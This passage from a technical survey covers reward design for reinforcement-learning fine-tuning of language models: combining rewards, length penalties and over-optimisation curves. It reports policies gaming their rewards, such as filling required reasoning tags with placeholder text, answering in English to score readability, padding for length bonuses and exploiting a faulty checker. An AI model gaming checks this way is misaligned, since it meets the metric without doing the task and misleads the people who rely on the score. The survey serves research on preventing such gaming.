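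With a format score of 0 or 1, the product acts as a gate, so a summary without tags gets a reward of 0 however good it is. The poor summary still gets a positive advantage, because its 0.20 is higher than the two zeros. The gate with a penalty gives the two tagged summaries almost the same advantage, so quality has little effect while some rollouts lack tags. Once all four have tags, the constant 1 cancels out and ROUGE alone sets the advantages, at −1.60, +0.53, +1.07 and 0. Under this rule, the model therefore learns format first and quality afterwards.

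The threshold rule rewards format only if the summary is good enough, and here it reinforces only the right one. But this depends on a well-chosen threshold. At 0.15, every summary would pass and the rule would become the plain sum.

Separate normalisation computes one set of advantages from the format scores (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another from the ROUGE scores, then adds them. This is equivalent to weighting the format reward by the ratio of the two standard deviations, recalculated for each group. Here the ratio is 0.19, just below the range that works, so the third summary still gets an advantage of +0.07.

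### Why weights often disappoint

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when uncorrelated rewards are summed, each reward's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

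The effect appears in translation from English into "easily readable" Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a formula for the readability of Japanese. Trained on the plain sum of the two, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One output paraphrased the English sentence in English and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, against 68.8% when the researchers normalised the two rewards separately. With a Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini preferred the translations produced with separate normalisation in 88.8% of comparisons, although both metrics hardly changed, so it was probably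 responding to something that neither reward measured.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that lowering the weight of the dominant reward is an unreliable remedy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In a parallel run, a smaller model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

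Some trainers change a reward's weight during the run. *PCQA-R1* (2026), which trains a model to rate the visual quality of 3D point clouds, keeps the weight on the format reward at 1 for the first fifth of training and then lowers it steadily to 0.3. This gives the policy time to learn the format, but the weight falls whether or not the policy has learned it.

Penalties need to be chosen as carefully as weights. *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (Jain, Singhvi and colleagues, 2025), a small study, trained a half-billion-parameter model to select or reject job applicants from their résumés. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for the decision, the numerical rating, the match in skills and the assessment of experience. In early runs, harsh penalties made the model too pessimistic, and milder ones fixed this. If the decision were the only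 reward, the size of the penalty would not matter in GRPO, because every rollout in a group concerns the same applicant and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. When the scores are summed, a larger penalty for selecting an unqualified applicant makes the decision outweigh the other three scores, but only in groups where the right decision is to reject.

The final model classified 91.4% of 104 synthetic test résumés correctly, compared with 89.4% before reinforcement learning, a difference of two résumés. The study gives stronger evidence that penalties can backfire than that the final reward works.

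### A gate in front of translation metrics

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained models to translate between English and Chinese with a gated reward, which scored translation quality only if the output had the right format. The policy had to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its translation between another. Output in the wrong format earned −3, and output in the right format earned 1 plus the quality score.

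They tried three quality scores. The first was BLEU, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second was COMETKiwi, a neural network trained on human ratings that compares the translation with the source text and needs no reference. The third was the sum of the two. They trained Qwen models for one pass over 13,130 examples, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. These are the English-to-Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

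| Quality score in the reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points but hardly changed COMETKiwi or XCOMET. Training on COMETKiwi raised COMETKiwi and XCOMET by about nine points each but lowered BLEU by eight. The mixed reward scored well on all three metrics. It produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, and the same happened with a 3-billion-parameter model and in the opposite translation direction. COMETKiwi may help the policy find better translations, which also match the reference more closely.

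The mixed policy has the best average, 62.25, slightly above GPT-4o's 61.86, but it was trained on two of the three metrics in that average. On XCOMET, which was not a reward for any policy, the policy trained on COMETKiwi alone leads by three points. XCOMET and COMETKiwi belong to the same family of learned metrics, so this lead may partly reflect shared biases, and only human ratings could settle which policy translates better. Training on BLEU alone is more clearly a weak choice, since from Chinese to English the resulting policy scored 82.12 on XCOMET, below the untrained model's 84.99.

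The gate could only check that the reasoning tags were present, not whether the text inside them was reasoning. Llama models, and Tower models built for translation, learned the format more slowly than Qwen and often filled the tags with minimal or stock placeholder text. This text matched the required pattern, so the output could still earn the quality score. Even the Qwen models sometimes wrote only one sentence inside the tags.

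Writing a placeholder instead of reasoning probably did little harm to translation quality. From English to Chinese, a Qwen policy trained without any required reasoning scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi and 76.03 on XCOMET, nearly the same as the policy that had to reason. A supervised model scored 67.25 and 74.29. The gate required a section that the task did not need, and the policy could meet that requirement with little effort by writing a placeholder.

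### Making the easy reward depend on the hard one

A gate can also work in the other direction, with the harder goal controlling access to the easier reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues changed their length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME were:

| Length reward | Combined by | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
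| For any short answer | Sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | Sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | Separate normalisation | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy under both methods but also produced more long answers. It also made the effect of the length weight predictable, since lowering the weight now steadily increased the share of long answers. Only the last combination was more accurate than the untrained model.

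*What Broke & Why* reports a related comparison for a policy that answered questions using tools. Training on answer overlap alone collapsed into excessive tool use. Adding auxiliary rewards as a plain sum prevented the collapse, but performance still declined. Granting these rewards only when the answer was correct, known as gating, worked better if the strength of the gate adapted during training. A gate of constant strength did worse than no gate, so the guide concludes that timing matters more than the size of the penalty.

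### Multiplying by length

The usual way to discourage long answers is to subtract a length penalty, as in $R-\lambda\ell$, where $R$ is the task reward, $\ell$ the length and $\lambda$ the penalty's weight. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that a policy can then raise its reward by shortening its answers without getting any right. In their experiments, training with this penalty lowered the task reward for every $\lambda$ they tried.

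GRPO's normalisation makes the shortcut worse. If four wrong answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, their task rewards are all 0, so their total rewards differ only by the length penalty. Their advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any $\lambda > 0$. A tiny penalty therefore trains the policy as strongly as a large one to write short answers to problems it cannot solve.

Their method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), multiplies instead:

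$$\hat{R}_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer now earns 0 at any length, so the group of four gives no signal. Because each answer's length is compared with its group's average, answers to hard problems can also be longer than answers to easy ones. The formula only works if rewards are never negative. If a wrong answer earned −1, the multiplication would bring longer wrong answers closer to 0, which would encourage padding.

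A strong length penalty can still penalize good answers for being thorough. To prevent this, the researchers require that an answer with the group's best reward and average length keep an advantage of at least zero. They try several values of $\alpha$ early in training and choose 0.33, the largest that almost always meets this condition. With $\alpha=1$, answers became much shorter but accuracy improved little. They also discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, since length would be the only difference.

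The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 13,213 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1 | 7,923 | 94.0 | 1,764 |

On a coding benchmark, GR3 used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 41.6, compared with GRPO's 42.4. In these tests, length control lowered scores little or not at all. Subtracting a length penalty only from the rewards of correct answers is not enough to prevent a larger drop. In a separate comparison, one method that did this scored between 60.5 and 76.0 on MATH500, while plain GRPO scored 87.2 and GR3 scored 88.7.

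Rewarding long answers can also lower accuracy, as Pradipta found in a bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems reached 48.4% accuracy with rewards for correctness and format. Adding a length bonus and a repetition penalty cut accuracy to 22.8%, and three of the five runs collapsed into wordy, empty answers. Adding a fifth reward, for phrases such as "Step 1", raised accuracy only to 29.9%.

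The thesis attributes the problem to complexity and recommends simple rewards, but the formula suggests a more specific cause. A wrong answer could gain up to 0.08 for length and lose at most 0.05 for repetition, so padding could still raise its reward after the full repetition penalty. In groups with no correct answer, normalisation would have scaled that small difference up to a full-sized update.

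When several graded scores are multiplied together, a single zero makes the whole reward zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the steps of a policy's reasoning, avoids this by multiplying by factors of the form $1-\lambda_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the share of steps with a particular fault and $\lambda_k$ is below 1. A fault can therefore lower the reward but not reduce it to zero. Brevity is another factor in the product, so shortening an answer raises the reward only if the answer keeps its useful reasoning.

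### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) and the method of Ichihara and colleagues both normalise each reward within its group before adding the rewards together. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Hugging Face's TRL library offers this as the setting `normalize_then_sum`, which the guide calls essential when rewards differ greatly in scale or variance.

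Liu, Dong and colleagues also argue that plain GRPO discards information. For example, with two rollouts and two right-or-wrong rewards, if one rollout earns neither reward, plain GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives it +1 for one and +2 for both.

The paper's experiments support the method, but less uniformly than its claim of consistent improvement suggests. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with a plain sum of the rewards and 32.8% with separate normalisation, while correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, left no correctly formatted answers. In mathematics, with three models and five benchmarks,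 separate normalisation gave higher accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and it never produced more overlong answers.

Normalising each reward separately also brings back GRPO's problem with tiny differences, now for every reward. ROUGE scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 would hardly matter beside a format score of 0 or 1 in a plain sum, but after separate normalisation they count as much as the format score. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the lower bound on the noise in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

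Another weakness is that a reward keeps its influence even after the policy has nearly mastered it, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. Suppose seven of eight rollouts have the right format but wrong answers, while the eighth has the only correct answer but the wrong format. The eighth gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for format, so its total is zero. Their method multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average score in the batch as a fraction of the possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength. If the whole batch looked like this group and $\gamma=1$, the format weight would be multiplied by 0.125 and the correctness weight by 0.875, giving the correct answer a total of +1.98 before the final rescaling.

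In mathematics, this method improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points on AIME 2024, with one training run per setting. It assumes that a policy scoring below the maximum can still improve by the difference. This assumption fails for ROUGE, because a policy whose good summaries never score above 0.4 will always seem to have more than half of the scale left to gain.

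Adding normalised rewards still lets a high score on one make up for failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average with a soft minimum, which leans towards a rollout's weakest score:

$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

$Z_j$ is the rollout's normalised score on reward $j$, and $M$ is the number of rewards. As $k$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the plain average, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the lowest score. With $k=1$, the four summaries from the first table get −0.98, +0.74, −0.43 and −0.62, so the summary without tags no longer gets a positive score.

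They tested this on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. The table gives scores on the HealthBench benchmark, averaged over five runs, at each run's best point and at the end of training.

| Combined by | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Separate normalisation, average | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
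| Separate normalisation, soft minimum | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

Separate normalisation did not prevent a steep late decline, but the soft minimum made it much smaller. At 7 billion parameters, asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as the soft minimum in the end. The researchers chose $k$ on the 7-billion-parameter runs and reused it for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's results are the fairer test. In a simpler task with only a correctness and a format reward, the model learned the format faster with the soft minimum, but its final accuracy was no better.

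Giving more weight to the lowest score is risky if that score is unreliable. When the researchers replaced one criterion's verdicts with noise, the soft minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and a strict minimum gave it 2.10 times an equal share.

### Combining a program with a judge

Programs can't check every requirement well, so *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the constraints in an instruction between two checkers. A program checks length, format and keywords, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model judges the rest, such as style. Each gives a score of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An answer that passes only the program's check therefore earns 0.5.

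They trained the supervised version of Tulu 3 with GRPO on about 22,000 instructions and then removed parts of the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Program and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for its own constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Program only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

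The program alone was the weakest reward on all three benchmarks, and on CFBench it left the model worse than before training. It did slightly worse than the judge's own constraints even on IFEval, where a program can check every constraint. One reason may be that about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so the program left most of them unchecked. The combination was best on two benchmarks and one point behind on the third.

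The judge's reasoning ability mattered more than its size. With a 72-billion-parameter judge that lacked long reasoning, the policy scored only 76.9 on IFEval. The reward rose faster with the judge alone than with the program alone. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because a judge is easier to fit or to hack. The judge took about 80% of each training step's time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this larger judge's verdicts needed one GPU instead of eight, and the policy it trained scored 80.0 on IFEval.

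## How true quality changes as the proxy is pushed

The total reward is still a proxy, however a trainer builds and combines its parts. As training raises the proxy, true quality usually rises at first, then levels off, and in many experiments falls while the proxy keeps climbing. The most careful measurements of this curve come from experiments with learned reward models. Researchers have tested only parts of it on rewards that a program computes.

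### Measuring optimisation pressure

Comparing runs requires a measure of how hard each one has pushed the policy towards high scores. The number of training steps is a poor measure, because a step with a high learning rate moves the policy further than a step with a low one. Researchers usually measure the KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

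The fraction is how many times more probable an answer has become, and KL is the average of its logarithm over the trained policy's answers. If every answer the policy now produces is 20 times as probable as it used to be, KL is log 20, or about 3. (All logarithms here are natural.) The formula covers whole answers, while GRPO's penalty averages over tokens, so an average of 0.05 per token adds up to about 20 for a 400-token answer.

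Best-of-n selection applies pressure without any training. The starting model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure amounts to a new policy, and its divergence from the starting model depends only on $n$, as long as no answers repeat or tie:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With best-of-n sampling, ten answers give a KL divergence of 1.4 from the starting model, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0. Each further unit of KL takes nearly three times as many answers, so best-of-n never gets very far from the starting model.

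Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plot quality against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement. KL can also rise without affecting the score, for example if the policy switches from British to American spelling.

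### Why the best-scoring answers disappoint

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$. The answer with the highest score is probably a good one, but it probably also has an error in its favour. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

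When true quality and scoring error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores is enough to make the selected score too high, even if no answer has gamed the metric.

Gao and colleagues point out that this formula can't explain a decline in true quality, because under it quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. For quality to fall, the large errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores.

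It takes very few such errors, as a small example shows. Suppose 99% of a policy's summaries are ordinary, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and scores equal to their quality. The other 1% are keyword lists, which are worthless but score just above 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
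| 10 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Among ten summaries, there is about a 10% chance of finding a keyword list, which is always selected if present. Otherwise, the selected summary is very good. With a hundred summaries, the chance rises to 63%. Although the score is exactly right for 99 summaries in 100, selecting the top scorer from a large enough set brings quality down to zero.

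### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a proxy to mislead at all. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

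A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise it and lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no plan that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

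The condition is much harder to meet for a language model, which spreads its probability over many answers, than for the robot, which follows a fixed plan. For example, three summaries might have proxy scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and true values of 0, 0.8 and 1, so the proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that always writes the middle summary earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.8. A policy that writes the best summary 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time earns 0.6 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

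Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the set of policies contains all probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or orders every policy exactly as the true reward does. No overlap metric or format check comes close to meeting either condition. They also prove that a more useful unhackable proxy always exists when the set is finite, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that rules out cases such as a set of only two policies. Even where such a proxy exists, a metric the trainer has already chosen, such as ROUGE, may still be hackable.

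As the paper itself stresses, however, a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. In the three-summary example, training that reached the highest possible proxy score would end at the best summary. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-written proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what trainers worry about. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves its true reward below that of the base policy. By this standard, a policy that has passed its peak true reward but is still better than the starting model is over-optimised but not reward hacking.

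### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve with human ratings would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

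The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain in the gold score over the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ mainly to ordinary noise in the proxy, and $\beta$ mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track the gold model's.

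The formulas are empirical. The one for best-of-n is better supported, because the researchers chose it when they had data only up to a thousand answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because an alternative with a finite slope extrapolated much worse.

For a worked example, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ in the formula for reinforcement learning. (These values are only for illustration.) The gain peaks where its derivative, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, is zero:

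$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}=e^{1.5}\approx 4.5,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx 20,\qquad R=\beta\,d_{\text{peak}}\approx 1.8$$

The gain is back to zero where $\log d=\alpha/\beta$, which is at $d=e^{2.5}\approx 12.2$, or a KL of about 148.

| KL | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
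| 225 | 15 | −1.2 |

The policy gets four fifths of the best possible gain at a fifth of the KL at which the gain peaks. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. Under this formula, the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-n, the factor is 4.

### Better proxies and bigger policies

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the worked example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

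Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

The larger of the two policies tested was no better at exploiting the proxy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

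When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

The main weakness of the design is that a gold model stands in for human judgement. In the paper's sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. So the curves measure how far a proxy departs from its gold model, and they leave out any additional error in the gold model's estimate of what people want.

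### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods use no reward model and instead adjust the policy to favour the preferred answer in pairs that people have already compared. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality even without a reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. When the constraint was loose, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

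Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the formula for best-of-n, did about as well. The data therefore support the view that the win rate rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't settle which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the comparisons don't fully determine which answers the policy should write. Suppose the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B equally. The sensible way to do this is to write each half the time, but the loss is just as low if the policy writes neither and always produces some answer C that nobody has judged.

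The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters. A likely explanation is that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies over-optimised less in both studies.

### How much optimisation the data can support

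Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy learns about it only from $M$ pairwise comparisons. They prove that a policy within a KL of $K$ from its starting point can gain at most

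$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ normally distributed values lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and both halves of the bound follow this pattern. A budget of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ answers. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy knows nothing about the rest.

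The limit on useful KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 7.1 to 13.3 and the maximum gain by 37%. Beyond the limit, the bound levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so the bound caps the height of the peak but does not describe the decline.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

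These results are stronger evidence against fast growth with data than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ did practically as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. $\sqrt{\log M}$ was better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed pool of answers, without training a policy, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning. It is also untested for human preferences.

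### Selecting summaries by ROUGE

The most direct evidence on an overlap metric comes from Stiennon and colleagues. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post with a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models. People then compared the chosen summaries with human-written references. As the number of generated summaries grew, the preference rate for those chosen by ROUGE rose at first, but it peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models.

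Choosing among 2,048 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 6.6, so true quality began to fall under fairly light optimisation pressure. A summary that copied the reference word for word would have had a perfect ROUGE score and tied with the reference in quality, so the fall did not come from a flaw at the top of the scale. The summaries chosen for their high ROUGE scores must have shared many of the reference's words without being as good.

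People supplied the true reward here, which makes the result stronger than a comparison of two models. But it is a single curve from one small model and one dataset, and it involved selection without training. The paper also reports over-optimisation of reward models under PPO, but for ROUGE under reinforcement learning it cites the 2017 experiment.

### What holds for other program-computed rewards

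A pass-or-fail checker behaves differently under best-of-n, because all passing answers tie. Suppose a model's program passes the tests with probability $q$ and is correct with probability $c$, and every correct program passes. If the model makes up to $n$ attempts and submits the first that passes, its chance of submitting a correct program is

$$\frac{c}{q}\,\big(1-(1-q)^n\big)$$

With $c=0.3$ and $q=0.4$, this rises from 0.30 for one attempt to 0.65 for four. With more attempts it levels off without declining, and it can never exceed 0.75.

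Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks as the checker and much larger hidden test suites to measure correctness. Weaker models passed the unit tests less often, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

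The curve of true quality bends down when wrong programs that pass the tests are counted as harmful, for example because they put bugs in working software. Programs for easy problems pass early, and most of them are correct. Programs for hard problems take more attempts to pass and are more often wrong, so later attempts add a larger share of wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, and that it could be zero for weak models if the harm from a bug outweighed the benefit of a correct program. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy generally rose with the number of sampled solutions, whether a program or a person marked them, but the gap between the two accuracy measures persisted.

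There is less evidence from actual training, and it is mixed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), short GRPO runs against a faulty checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct ones fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, a pattern that held across all five random seeds. However, more than half of the answers the checker accepted at the start were already wrong, so the policy did not have to discover the fault first. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts using a reward that compares graph structures, found no such collapse. Training ran for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. GPT-4o's independent rating of the charts rose along with the reward, then fell only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

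Some reports of over-optimisation on checkable rewards describe a problem closer to overfitting. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the term to the late part of a run, but it compares training and validation scores from the same checker. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes training reward that keeps rising without a matching rise in test accuracy.

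Nobody appears to have fitted either of Gao and colleagues' formulas to a program-computed reward. The experiments with ROUGE, unit tests and charts track quality against the number of attempts or training steps, so they show where a curve bends but don't give values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theoretical limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain does not depend on the comparisons, so it applies to any proxy if the quality of the starting model's answers is normally distributed.

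The findings about size and data have no obvious counterpart for a metric like ROUGE, which has no parameters and does not learn from comparisons. Extra references or test cases might lower $\beta$ as extra comparisons do, but this is a guess. A score computed by a program usually has a maximum. Once every rollout reaches it, the reward no longer drives changes in the policy, whether or not quality has already passed its peak.

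## Gaming observed in models trained on metrics

Several research teams found that a reward they had chosen produced summaries that trail off into single words, a mathematics answer made only of required keywords, or translations into the wrong language. A falling quality curve doesn't show these specific failures. The loopholes were accidental, and in each case the reward left out something its designers had taken for granted.

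### Summaries that end in fragments

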